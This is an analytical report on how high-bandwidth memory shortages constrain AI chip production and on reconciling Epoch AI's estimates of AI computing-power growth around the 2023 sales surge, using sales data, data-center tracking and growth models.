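HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. A manufacturer builds memory circuits on a silicon wafer, makes thousands of tiny vertical holes in it, and fills them with metal to carry signals. It grinds the wafer thinner than a human hair, cuts it into dies, and bonds them in stacks with their vertical connections aligned. A separate die at the bottom connects each stack to the processor. In the HBM3E generation, a stack of 12 memory dies holds 36 gigabytes, 50 percent more than the earlier version, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024).

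Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because they would otherwise spend much of their time waiting for data. A chip running a language model must read the numbers the model learned in training from memory to produce each word or part of a word. Micron claims that its HBM3E has more than 20 times the bandwidth of a standard server module of DDR5, an ordinary type of DRAM. A chip with more HBM can also run larger models and serve more users at once, even if its peak arithmetic speed is the same.

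HBM uses more silicon per bit than ordinary memory. Micron said in 2024 that, across the industry, HBM3E takes about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits with the same manufacturing process. The vertical connections and extra data circuits take up space on each die, and one faulty die can ruin a whole stack. For example, if each die had a 98 percent chance of surviving stacking, about 78 percent of 12-die stacks would work.

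By June 2026, Micron put the ratio at more than three to one and rising, according to S&P Global (2026). Samsung expects the HBM4E and HBM5 generations to need larger dies with more metal layers, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026).

Making more HBM reduces the total amount of memory a factory can produce. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, a company that moves 30 percent of its wafers from DDR5 to HBM reduces its total output in bits by 20 percent.

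### Memory per chip

The table shows how much HBM each of Nvidia's main AI chips contains. The A100 and Rubin capacities come from Nvidia's specifications, and the others are the figures Epoch AI uses.

| Chip | First shipped | HBM (GB) | Peak speed (H100e) | GB per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 40 or 80 | 0.32 | 125 or 250 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 | 1 | 141 |
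| B200 | 2024 | 192 | 2.53 | 76 |
| B300 | 2025 | 288 | 2.53 | 114 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 288 | | |

The H100 has no more memory than the 80-gigabyte version of the A100. If most of the A100s sold in late 2022 were that version, Nvidia's use of HBM rose about 2.7-fold over the following year, in line with its chip sales, while the computing power it added rose 5.8-fold.

In 2024 this reversed, and memory grew faster than computing power. In the fourth quarter Nvidia sold about 680,000 H200s, 201,000 B200s and 326,000 H20s, the weaker chips for China, which have 96 gigabytes each. Together they contained about 166 million gigabytes of HBM, 4.4 times as much as the chips sold a year earlier, while the number of chips rose 2.6-fold and their computing power 2.8-fold. The H20s contained 19 percent of the memory but provided only 4 percent of the computing power.

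Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's use of HBM nearly tripled again in 2025, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. In the first three quarters of that year, Nvidia sold only about 25 percent more chips than a year earlier. Some of the memory went into stock or into unsold chips, including about 700,000 H200s.

Nvidia's choice of chips also affects how much computing power a limited supply of memory can support. The memory in one million B300s would be enough for 1.5 million B200s, which would have 50 percent more total peak computing power. By the fourth quarter of 2025, however, the B300 made up 63 percent of Nvidia's chip sales. Nvidia may have lacked the packaging capacity for that many more B200s, but its customers also valued the B300's extra memory, which H100e figures don't include.

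### Selling out years in advance

SK hynix said in October 2025 that its HBM had been sold out since 2023, according to the Korean newspaper 아시아경제's report *'슈퍼사이클' SK하이닉스 "HBM, 2027년까지 공급 부족"*. Micron entered the HBM3E market later. By March 2024, it had sold its entire 2024 supply and allocated most of its 2025 supply. By June, it had sold out for 2025 as well and agreed prices for most of that year's supply, according to its *Fiscal Q3 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024).

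Micron's early HBM3E sales were small, at just over $100 million in the quarter to May 2024, or about 3 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the world market in the second quarter. SK hynix's statement is stronger evidence of a shortage, because it had more than half of the HBM market.

Samsung could not quickly make up the difference. Nvidia tests each supplier's memory before using it, and Samsung struggled to get its HBM3E through those tests for much of 2024 and 2025. Jacobs reports in *SK Hynix sells out DRAM, NAND, and HBM capacity into 2026* that Samsung had just over a quarter of the HBM market by late 2025.

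By October 2025, SK hynix had sold its 2026 capacity for ordinary DRAM and NAND (the flash memory used for storage) as well as HBM. It expected the Stargate data-center project alone to need more than twice the industry's existing HBM capacity. In December, Micron announced in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that it had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM, including HBM4, the new generation that Nvidia uses in Vera Rubin. Micron began shipping HBM4 for that system in March 2026.

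Customers then tried to secure memory for several years at a time. In July 2026 SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, predicted that the industry's worst shortage ever would come in 2027 and that demand would exceed his company's capacity beyond 2030, according to TechCentral's *More bad news for memory prices*. In October the company said it had sold all its DRAM and HBM capacity through 2029 and expected the shortage to last until 2030. It had signed long-term contracts, usually for five years, with 14 major customers, according to 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約*.

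Those contracts covered just over half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, so some of the capacity it called sold out must depend on other commitments, which may be less firm. Samsung had contracts with ten large customers for 60 to 70 percent of its capacity and had allocated all its HBM4 for 2027. It expected the shortage to worsen that year and continue in 2028.

Memory makers have an interest in predicting long shortages, because customers who expect them accept higher prices and longer contracts. Their forecasts have also changed quickly. In October 2025 SK hynix expected HBM to remain scarce in 2027, but a year later it expected a shortage until 2030. The bank UBS predicted only that DRAM would be scarce until at least the second quarter of 2028.

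Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and the lithography machines those lines would need, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). This suggests that they did not expect to find enough memory on the open market.

### Packaging, memory and processor dies compared

In March 2026, Epoch AI compared the amount of each component used for AI chips in 2025 with the world's supply. It started with its estimates of chips sold by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, then added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. From each chip's specifications and the share of parts that fail, it calculated how many processor and packaging wafers and how much HBM these companies had used.

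To estimate the supply of processor wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- to 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices and added about a tenth for other manufacturers. It estimated packaging supply from published figures for TSMC's capacity. For HBM, it used Micron's estimates of the market's size in dollars. It also allowed for production time, since manufacturers make the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package them about eight weeks before.

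The four designers used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. Epoch AI later revised these shares to about 87 percent of packaging, 90 percent of HBM and 10 percent of processor wafers.

Sold-out production and rising prices are better evidence of scarcity than AI companies' high share of the HBM and CoWoS supply. Few products other than AI chips use either one, so AI companies would take most of the supply even if there were plenty. Chip designers could get more processor wafers by outbidding phone and computer companies, but they had few other buyers to outbid for memory and packaging, so they mostly had to wait for new capacity.

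The share of HBM had room to rise in 2024 because Chinese companies were also large buyers. Epoch AI's later quarterly estimates show the tightest limit on AI chip production moving from packaging to memory.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

In late 2024 Chinese companies stockpiled HBM before new US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks in December. Memory makers could therefore be sold out even while packaging limited American chip designers more than memory did. The controls then freed some memory capacity for those designers, although much of what the Chinese companies had bought was an older type of HBM that Nvidia's new chips could not use.

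Epoch AI's estimates do not cover 2023, but its *AI Chip Components* reports that all three components have been in tight supply since that year. TSMC's statements at the time suggest that packaging was the main limit, and the H100 needed no more memory than the larger-memory version of the A100. Packaging probably remained the tightest limit until early 2025, and HBM became the tightest later that year. In 2026 memory was still very scarce, and TSMC was also short of packaging and processor wafers.

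The quarterly shares are less certain than the yearly ones. For the first quarter of 2025, many of Epoch AI's simulations put packaging demand above the estimated supply, which would be impossible if both estimates were right. The estimated HBM share for the fourth quarter depends heavily on how much of Nvidia's year-end stock used memory from that quarter. Epoch AI also omits parts held for Google's and Amazon's chips, so it probably understates their use.

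The four designers' spending on HBM rose 2.6-fold between 2024 and 2025, from $12.1 billion to $31.5 billion. The whole HBM market grew about 1.9-fold, and the designers' share of it grew about 1.4-fold, from 66 to 90 percent. In proportional terms, the larger share accounts for roughly a third of the growth in their spending. Their share cannot grow that much again, since they now use almost all HBM.

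Memory also makes up a growing share of spending on AI chip components, rising from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The later figure could be as low as 54 percent or as high as 73 percent if errors in all the components' costs compound.

### How the shortage reached ordinary memory

Memory makers entered the boom with less capacity than they had in 2022. After a slump in 2023, Micron was still cutting its spending on wafer equipment, and it expected to end its 2024 fiscal year with at least 10 percent less wafer capacity than at its 2022 peak. It had been reusing older equipment for newer processes, which put more bits on each wafer but reduced the number of wafers it could make. Micron believed its competitors had done the same.

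HBM took up a growing share of DRAM wafers. According to Asia Business Daily, it made up 20 to 30 percent of SK hynix's DRAM shipments in 2025 but more than half of the company's operating profit. If the shipment share is measured in bits, and HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, it used 43 to 56 percent of SK hynix's DRAM wafers. Demand for ordinary server memory was also rising, and Micron expected server sales to grow by nearly a fifth that year.

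Less memory was left for phones and personal computers. In the quarter to November 2025, Micron's revenue from memory for these devices rose 13 percent from the previous quarter even though it shipped less. Its margin on consumer memory was 88 percent in late 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, but consumer memory was still the only part of its business with falling shipments. Samsung expected worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10 percent in 2026. Micron closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand, according to Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*.

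Little of the extra spending on Micron's products bought more memory. The company's revenue was $54.2 billion in the quarter to early September 2026, 4.8 times as much as a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*. Micron had planned to ship about 20 percent more bits in 2026. If it did, its average price per bit roughly quadrupled, though part of that increase came from selling more HBM and other expensive products.

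### How quickly supply can grow

Micron expected the industry to ship only about 20 percent more DRAM bits in 2026, despite high prices. The main obstacle was cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where companies make chips, which Micron said were taking longer to build around the world. A company can increase production somewhat by moving to a newer process, but it needs more cleanroom space to add many more wafers.

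Factories planned early in the boom will start adding supply only in 2027. Micron began building an HBM packaging factory in Singapore in January 2025 and expected it to add capacity from 2027, according to its *Fiscal Q2 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Its first new memory factory in Idaho should produce wafers from mid-2027, and a second should open by the end of 2028. Micron once thought its New York factory might add supply in fiscal 2028, but by December 2025 it expected none from there until at least 2030. Most of the further investment it announced in 2026 will provide cleanrooms only from late 2028.

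SK hynix can expand a little sooner. It opened a factory in Cheongju early, after two years of construction, and expected it to increase HBM production in 2026. But another plant it is building, for $13 billion, will not start operating until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

The South Korean government plans to double the country's memory production capacity within five years, an increase of only about 15 percent a year. By comparison, TSMC's packaging capacity nearly doubled in 2025. Newer processes will put more bits on each wafer, so memory output can grow faster than factory capacity, but still much more slowly than computing power has grown in recent years.

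HBM output can grow faster than total memory output for a while, as manufacturers move wafers away from ordinary memory. But if HBM used a quarter of all DRAM wafers, doubling its output twice would use every wafer, unless factories expanded or put more bits on each wafer. Chip designers can also use less memory for each unit of computing power. Rubin holds no more HBM than a B300 but has a much faster processor, so the same memory supply supports more H100e.

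## Evidence from working data centers

Satellite images, building permits and company announcements show which data centers are running, which helps check whether the chips sold during the boom went into use. The data centers identified from these sources accounted for a little under half of the AI computing power estimated to be running by late 2026, mostly at sites that opened in 2024 or later. There is much less evidence about the chips sold in 2023.

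### The largest machines, 2019 to 2025

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, covers about 500 machines that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. The researchers included a machine if its AI chips were on one campus and it had at least 1 percent of the computing power of the leading machine at the time. They found machines through automated web searches for announcements and through public rankings, then checked the results by hand.

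The computing power of leading machines grew 2.5x a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.4x to 2.7x), doubling every nine months, based on the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. The number of chips per machine and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6x a year. Hardware costs grew 1.9x a year and power needs 2.0x.

The dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of all AI supercomputer capacity, and the coverage is uneven. It includes about 43 percent of Meta's H100s but 5 percent of Google's H100s and less than 4 percent of its TPUs. It is therefore a poor guide to the growth of the total stock.

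### Whether growth changed in 2023

The researchers fitted a single growth rate to the whole period, but growth looks much less steady in their list of leading machines. They calculated the list's H100 equivalents from 16-bit speed, whereas the chip sales figures use 8-bit speed.

| Date | Leading machine | H100 equivalents | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit, US government | 3,492 | 13 |
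| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight, China | 6,008 | |
| June 2022 | Frontier, US government | 14,566 | 40 |
| June 2023 | Frontier, US government | 14,566 | 40 |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI | 24,576 | 40 |
| March 2025 | xAI Colossus | 200,000 | 300 |

The leader's computing power grew about 1.4x a year up to June 2023 and about 4.5x a year from then until March 2025. Most of the increase came after June 2024, a year after Nvidia's sales began rising sharply.

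Part of this change reflects who owned the machines. Over the whole period, the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7x a year, while the leading public ones grew 1.9x. When a faster-growing group overtakes a slower one, the record starts to grow faster even if neither group has sped up.

The list also misses some large sites. Epoch AI estimates that Google's data center in Papillion, Nebraska, had 79 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment in January 2023, about twice Frontier's power, and 237 MW by August 2024. Project Osmium, a Microsoft site that OpenAI uses, had 48 MW in January 2021 and 95 MW by June 2023.

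In these records, the largest site's power grew about 1.3x a year from January 2021 to June 2023, and 2.3x a year from then until August 2024. This also suggests growth sped up around 2023. But Epoch AI thinks its data is likely to include the actual largest site only from 2024 onward, so much of the apparent speedup could be due to a larger early site missing from the data.

### Why the largest site and the total can grow at different rates

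Nvidia sold about 1.1 million H100e of computing power in 2023, enough for roughly 45 machines the size of Meta's in the table. Chip sales can therefore surge while the largest single machine hardly grows, if buyers spread the chips over many sites.

The largest data center's computing power can also grow faster than the world's total for years, because it is still a small share of that total. At the end of 2025 the largest site was Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. It had about 470,000 H100e, or 2.3 percent of the world's total sold by then. If the largest site's computing power grew 3.3x a year and the total grew 2.5x, its share would take two and a half years to double.

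Companies have different reasons for building large sites and for buying more chips overall. Training a large model is easier with many chips in one place, while chips that answer users' requests can be spread among many data centers. A single site also depends on local power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the largest site will need 9 gigawatts (GW) in 2030, but questions whether one site could easily get that much. It predicts that power shortages will push companies to split training between sites, which would slow the growth of the largest site without necessarily slowing the growth of total computing power.

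### Records since August 2024

In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. Epoch AI measured this trend from the opening of xAI's Colossus, almost two years after ChatGPT's release, because that was when the boom began to produce finished data centers.

The rate is uncertain because it comes from only about ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI varied the size and opening date of each site within plausible limits, most results fell between 2.3x and 5.1x a year. That range includes the 2.5x a year that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found for 2019 to 2025, and the similar rate that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives for quarterly chip sales since 2024. The records therefore don't show that the largest sites are growing faster than before, or faster than the total.

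The power record grew more slowly, from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3x a year. The gap between the two growth rates implies that computing power per watt improved about 1.4x a year. That is close to the 1.34x a year that Pilz and his colleagues found for earlier machines, which came almost entirely from more efficient chips.

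Estimates for individual sites can change a lot. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio as the largest operating site, with about 760,000 H100e. In Epoch AI's later ranking, the largest is xAI's Colossus 2, with 1.11 million H100e. Prometheus is not in the top five, and the fifth-largest site has 637,000 H100e, so Epoch AI has presumably lowered its estimate for Prometheus.

Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when several bigger projects are due. The world's total computing power could still grow in the meantime, even if the size of the largest site did not. Stargate Abilene in Texas, for example, doubled from about 510,000 H100e in May 2026 to 1.02 million without becoming the largest site.

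### How much of the total is visible

Epoch AI usually starts its estimate of a site's computing power with the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the fans outside a building indicate how much power the equipment inside can use. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. They estimate the number of chips by dividing a site's power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. They expect 80 percent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

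Epoch AI compares the computing power at these sites with chip sales, allowing three months for installation. At the end of March 2026, the sites it tracked had 5.2 million H100e in operation, or 26 percent of the 20.2 million sold through 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put this share at 44 percent across 86 sites in September 2026, and the estimate reached 46 percent in December, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

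Coverage rose partly because the researchers added sites, so the increase doesn't mean buyers were using up a backlog of idle chips. The remaining computing power could be in smaller data centers, in large ones that Epoch AI hasn't found, or in storage.

The check isn't fully independent of the sales data either. Where the type of chip is unknown, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of what each company owned, assuming that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. If the real delay was longer, some sites would contain older chips and less computing power than estimated. Power figures based on cooling equipment or permits don't have this problem, but cooling equipment shows how many chips a building can support, not how many are running.

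The check is weakest for 2023 because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and many of the chips sold in the surge probably went into those data centers.

### The power needed to run the chips

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold from 2022 to 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied each chip's rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment.

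Large AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance. If all the chips sold by the end of 2025 were installed, they would therefore draw about 18 to 24 GW on average, out of a full capacity of 30 GW. Electricity use below 30 GW would not by itself show that chips were still in warehouses.

The 96 sites that Epoch AI now tracks have a total capacity of 19.6 GW, including cooling. That is about two-thirds of what the chips sold through 2025 would need, although some of this capacity serves chips sold in 2026.

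The 2023 surge needed far less power. Colossus used about 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 1.3 million AI chips Nvidia sold in 2023 would have needed about 2 GW, and the 3.8 million it sold in 2024 nearly 6 GW. Both figures are probably too high, because the chips sold included the A100 and the H20, which use less power than the H100.

Data-center capacity as a whole was growing much more slowly than chip sales. Fierce Network's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* reports an estimate by Synergy Research Group that the capacity of all large cloud data centers, for every use, took a little under four years to double, or grew about 1.2x a year. AI chips must have taken up a rising share of that capacity, as they did of the hyperscalers' budgets. Buyers could probably fit most of the 2023 chips into buildings they already had or had nearly finished,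 but the much larger purchases of 2025 required new sites.

### The delay between sale and operation

Building a data center takes much longer than installing its chips. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the very large sites Epoch AI tracks. At that pace, a site started just after ChatGPT's release would have been ready between early 2024 and mid-2026. Projects can also fall behind after construction begins. In January 2025, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

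A shortage of power can also delay the use of chips. Colossus opened in mid-2024 with a grid connection of only 8 MW, according to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*, and a dozen or so on-site gas turbines supplied the rest. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the grid connection alone could have run about 5,000 chips, or about 5 percent of the 100,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates the site had by early September.

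Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter, which is a reasonable estimate for a buyer with a building and power ready. It matches CoreWeave's installation time in early 2025, which has since fallen. But the data-center records can't confirm the average delay, because Epoch AI uses the same assumption to produce some of its estimates.

A shortening delay speeds up the measured growth of running chips, just as a lengthening one slows it. If the sold stock grows 2.5x in a year while the delay falls from three months to one, the running stock gets fourteen months of growth in that year and grows 2.9x. Faster installation could therefore be mistaken for faster growth in chip supply.

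A longer delay can make a one-time jump look like a lasting change. The table uses the earlier example, in which additions jump to 2.5 times their old path in year 1 and then grow 2.3x a year. The last column assumes that before year 1 buyers installed every chip in the year they bought it, but from year 1 onward they install half of each year's purchases the following year.

| Year | Growth of sold stock | Growth of running stock |
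|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3x | 2.6x |
| 2 | 2.8x | 3.0x |
| 3 | 2.5x | 2.5x |
| 4 | 2.4x | 2.4x |

The delay removes the sharp peak in year 1. For the first two years, the running stock grows almost exactly as it would if additions had started growing threefold a year, and the two cases differ clearly only in year 3. Public records of working machines can make the timing even less clear. Most start dates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* come from the first public report of a machine, which the researchers expect to be a few weeks to a few months after it began running.

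## Growth before, during and after 2023

Epoch AI has published three estimates of how fast AI computing power has grown, and they seem to contradict one another. The latest, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, gives separate rates for the 2023 surge and the years since.

| Published | What the rate measures | Period | Growth per year | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stock of running Nvidia chips | 2019–2024 | 2.3x | 2.2x–2.5x |
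| January 2026 | Quarterly sales, five designers | 2022–2025 | 3.3x | 2.7x–4.1x |
| October 2026 | Quarterly sales | 2023 | about 6x | |
| October 2026 | Quarterly sales | since 2024 | about 2.5x | |

Most of the disagreement between the estimates disappears when they cover the same period and measure the same thing, either the total stock of computing power or the additions to it. The remaining conflict is that 2023 was the slowest year of growth in the data behind the 2.3x rate, although Nvidia's sales surged that year.

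### Sales growth described as growth of the total

Epoch AI's 3.3x annual rate measures growth in quarterly sales, but Epoch described it as growth in total capacity, and others have repeated that description. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that, according to Stanford University's AI Index 2026, global AI computing capacity has grown 3.3x a year, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Growing that total by 3.3x a year would give about 610 million H100 equivalents after three years, compared with 270 million at 2.5x a year.

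In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues project about 200 million AI chips in data centers by the end of 2028, assuming that the number doubles every nine months. Epoch AI found that doubling time for the computing power added each quarter, which grows partly because each new chip is faster. If performance per chip keeps improving 1.6x a year and the computing power sold grows 2.5x a year, the number of chips sold grows only about 1.6x a year and doubles in about a year and a half.

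The 3.3x figure is also less certain than its range suggests. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of quarterly sales, using only the complete quarters in the late-January edition of the database, gives 3.9x a year. Including the incomplete quarters at each end lowers this to 3.4x, because the last one covers less than four weeks of Nvidia's sales and so appears to show a sharp fall. Epoch AI marks those quarters as incomplete but doesn't mention removing them from the fit. It published the rate three weeks before that edition, so the data it used may have differed in other ways too.

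Amazon, AMD and Huawei appear late in the data, which inflates the growth rate and partly cancels an error in the opposite direction. Nvidia's sales alone grew 3.3x a year over the complete quarters, compared with 3.9x for all five designers.

### Nvidia's stock from 2018 to 2024

Unlike the sales database, the older estimate goes back to before the boom. Epoch AI began with its records of AI data centers, which account for about a fifth of Nvidia's data-center sales. For each quarter, it multiplied the number of chips that went into operation by their estimated price. It compared the result with Nvidia's data-center revenue from three months earlier, then scaled up the number of chips to account for the missing data centers. Finally, it subtracted chips that had probably failed, assuming an average life of five years.

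The series measures 16-bit operations, and an H100 performs about 990 trillion of these per second. The next table adds up Epoch AI's figures for each chip generation and converts the total to H100e.

| End of year | Nvidia stock (thousand H100e) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 26 | |
| 2019 | 55 | 2.1x |
| 2020 | 138 | 2.5x |
| 2021 | 336 | 2.4x |
| 2022 | 861 | 2.6x |
| 2023 | 1,438 | 1.7x |
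| 2024 | 3,945 | 2.7x |

The stock grew 2.33x a year from the end of 2018 to the end of 2021 and 2.27x a year over the next three years. These figures alone show no acceleration.

Epoch AI tested whether its assumptions affected the result. Assuming that prices fell by 10 to 40 percent a year gave growth of 2.3x to 2.4x. Leaving out the largest data center in each quarter gave 2.4x, and grouping the data by year instead of by quarter gave 2.1x. But all these tests check only the average over the whole period. Counting chips in the wrong year can leave that average almost unchanged while badly distorting the growth of both years.

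### Why 2023 looks slow

The three-month delay explains much of the conflict. Epoch AI counts chips three months after their sale, so growth in 2023 reflects chips that Nvidia sold between October 2022 and September 2023, and the last and largest quarter of the surge counts towards 2024. According to the sales database, Nvidia sold about 723,000 H100e in the 12 months to September 2023, compared with 1.1 million in calendar 2023.

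Falling prices matter about as much. The stock series gains 525,000 H100e in 2022, equivalent to about 1.7 million A100s, all from the Ampere generation, which includes the A100. Nvidia's revenue for the matching four quarters was about $14.7 billion, and Epoch AI assumed that 80 percent of it came from AI chips, which implies a price of roughly $7,000 per A100. The sales database uses a price of about $12,000 and lists Nvidia's 2022 sales as only 292,000 H100e.

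Epoch AI assumed that chip prices fell 30 percent a year after launch, or by about half in two years, which roughly matched reported prices for older chips. At a lower price, the same revenue represents more chips, so this assumption raises the estimate of chips sold in 2022 and the stock from which growth in 2023 is measured.

The assumption that chips always bring in 80 percent of data-center revenue has a smaller effect in the same direction. Epoch AI's later figures put compute at 75 percent of that revenue in fiscal 2023 (roughly calendar 2022), 82 percent in fiscal 2024 and 89 percent in fiscal 2025. The assumption therefore overestimates the number of chips for 2022 and underestimates it for 2024.

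Hopper chips also appear late in the stock series. At the end of 2023 the series contained about 465,000 H100e of them, but Nvidia had already sold 602,000 by the end of September. Either buyers took more than three months to install H100s that year, or the data centers Epoch AI knew about had fewer of them than average. The gap had closed by the end of 2024, when the stock series contained about 3.0 million H100e of Hopper chips, the same number the sales database shows as sold by that September.

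Chip retirements had little effect on the total in 2023, when the computing power of the older Volta chips fell by about 30,000 H100e, or 3 percent of the total.

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the published series.

| Change | Nvidia stock growth in 2023 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.67x |
| Add back the retired Volta chips | 1.70x |
| Use sales from October 2022 to September 2023 for the additions | 1.84x |
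| Use sales from calendar 2023 instead | 2.27x |
| Use the sales database for 2022 as well | 2.74x |

The size of each step depends on the order in which the steps are taken, but the delay and the lower estimate for 2022 account for most of the difference in any order. The surge in sales is compatible with the slow growth of the stock because part of the 2023 surge reached data centers in 2024, and because the series probably includes several hundred thousand H100e for 2022 that Nvidia never sold.

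### Joining the two series

Neither source covers the whole period, so comparing the boom with the earlier trend requires joining the two. The simplest method is to add each later year's sales to the Nvidia stock at the end of 2021. An A100 has 0.32 times the speed of an H100 in both 8-bit and 16-bit operations, so the change of unit makes no difference for these chips. The conversion is less exact for Volta chips, which made up a third of the stock in 2021, because their matrix units handled only 16-bit numbers.

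The database's figures for the first quarter of 2022 begin on January 31, so the calculation scales them up to a full quarter, which gives about 70,000 H100e. For the last quarter of 2025, it uses the 2.96 million H100e given earlier. Epoch AI separately lists $48 billion of spending on Nvidia chips in that quarter, which would buy almost exactly that much computing power at the database's approximate prices.

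However, the simple method includes only chips that were already running in the 2021 year-end stock, and counts later chips from the day they were sold. It therefore leaves out the chips that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2021, which were still waiting to be installed. A better comparison applies the three-month delay throughout and uses the stock series to fill in the missing quarter, about 91,000 H100e.

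The old trend in the table grows 2.33x a year, the average for 2019 to 2021. All stocks are in thousands of H100e.

| End of year | Old trend | Simple join | Simple join ÷ trend | Delayed join | Delayed join ÷ trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 336 | 336 | 1.00 | 336 | 1.00 |
| 2022 | 783 | 628 | 0.80 | 642 | 0.82 |
| 2023 | 1,823 | 1,724 | 0.95 | 1,365 | 0.75 |
| 2024 | 4,249 | 5,048 | 1.19 | 3,901 | 0.92 |
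| 2025 | 9,899 | 13,977 | 1.41 | 11,108 | 1.12 |

With the delay, the joined series reaches 3.90 million H100e at the end of 2024, and the original stock series reaches 3.95 million. The two methods give different arrival times for the chips but nearly the same final total. Both methods start from Nvidia's revenue, which makes the match less convincing.

In both versions, the stock of AI computing power fell about a fifth below its old trend in 2022, when Nvidia's sales were flat, so a large part of the apparent boom was a recovery from a weak year. Even with the surge in chip sales in 2023, the stock had not risen back above the trend by the end of that year. In the version with the delay, it did not do so until 2025.

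Whether the stock then rose above the trend depends on the growth rate assumed for the trend. At 2.2x a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the delayed stock was 1.4 times the trend at the end of 2025. At 2.5x, the high end, it was 0.85 times the trend and had never caught up. The results differ this much because a small difference in the yearly rate compounds over four years. These figures therefore do not rule out that Nvidia's stock followed its earlier trend, apart from a temporary dip below it.

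Growth was still faster than the old average at the end of the period. The delayed stock grew 2.9x in 2024 and again in 2025. Some of that growth was catching up, but if the stock had only been returning to trend, its growth should have slowed by 2025.

The joined series also gives a better figure for how fast the total has grown since the end of 2021. Nvidia's stock of computing power multiplied by 2.4 a year with the delay and 2.5 without it. Both rates are well below the 3.3x a year that press reports give for total capacity, although that figure also covers other chip designers.

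### Separating a jump from a faster rate

Economists use a regression with a break to separate a change in level from a change in growth. For the computing power A that Nvidia adds each quarter, it is

ln A(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·D(t)·(t − T)

Here t is time in years and T is the date of the break. D(t) is 0 before the break and 1 from then on. The old growth factor is eᵇ, the jump multiplies additions by eᶜ, and the growth factor after the break is eᵇ⁺ᵈ. A one-time jump would give a positive c and a d near zero, while a lasting increase in the growth rate would give a positive d, with or without a jump.

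The surge took most of 2023, so a model with a sudden break fits the data poorly. One alternative is to leave out 2023, fit one line to the four quarters of 2022 and another to the eight quarters of 2024 and 2025, and compare the two lines in early 2024. Nvidia's additions grew 1.1x a year along the first line and 2.7x a year along the second, and in early 2024 the second line is 6.2 times as high as the first. Taken literally, these results mean that the boom brought both a large jump in additions and a much faster growth rate.

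But 2022 is a poor baseline for normal growth because Nvidia was between product generations. The longer record suggests a pre-boom rate of about 2.1x a year. That estimate comes from Nvidia's revenue and the usual improvement in price-performance, and additions in the joined data grew at a similar rate, 2.0x to 2.2x a year, between 2019 and 2022. The next table shows how the result changes with the growth path assumed before the boom.

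| Old path | Jump by early 2024 | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to 2022 | 6.2x | 1.1x | 2.7x |
| 2.1x a year from the 2022 level | 2.3x | 2.1x | 2.7x |
| 2.1x a year from the 2021 level | 1.3x–1.6x | 2.1x | 2.7x |

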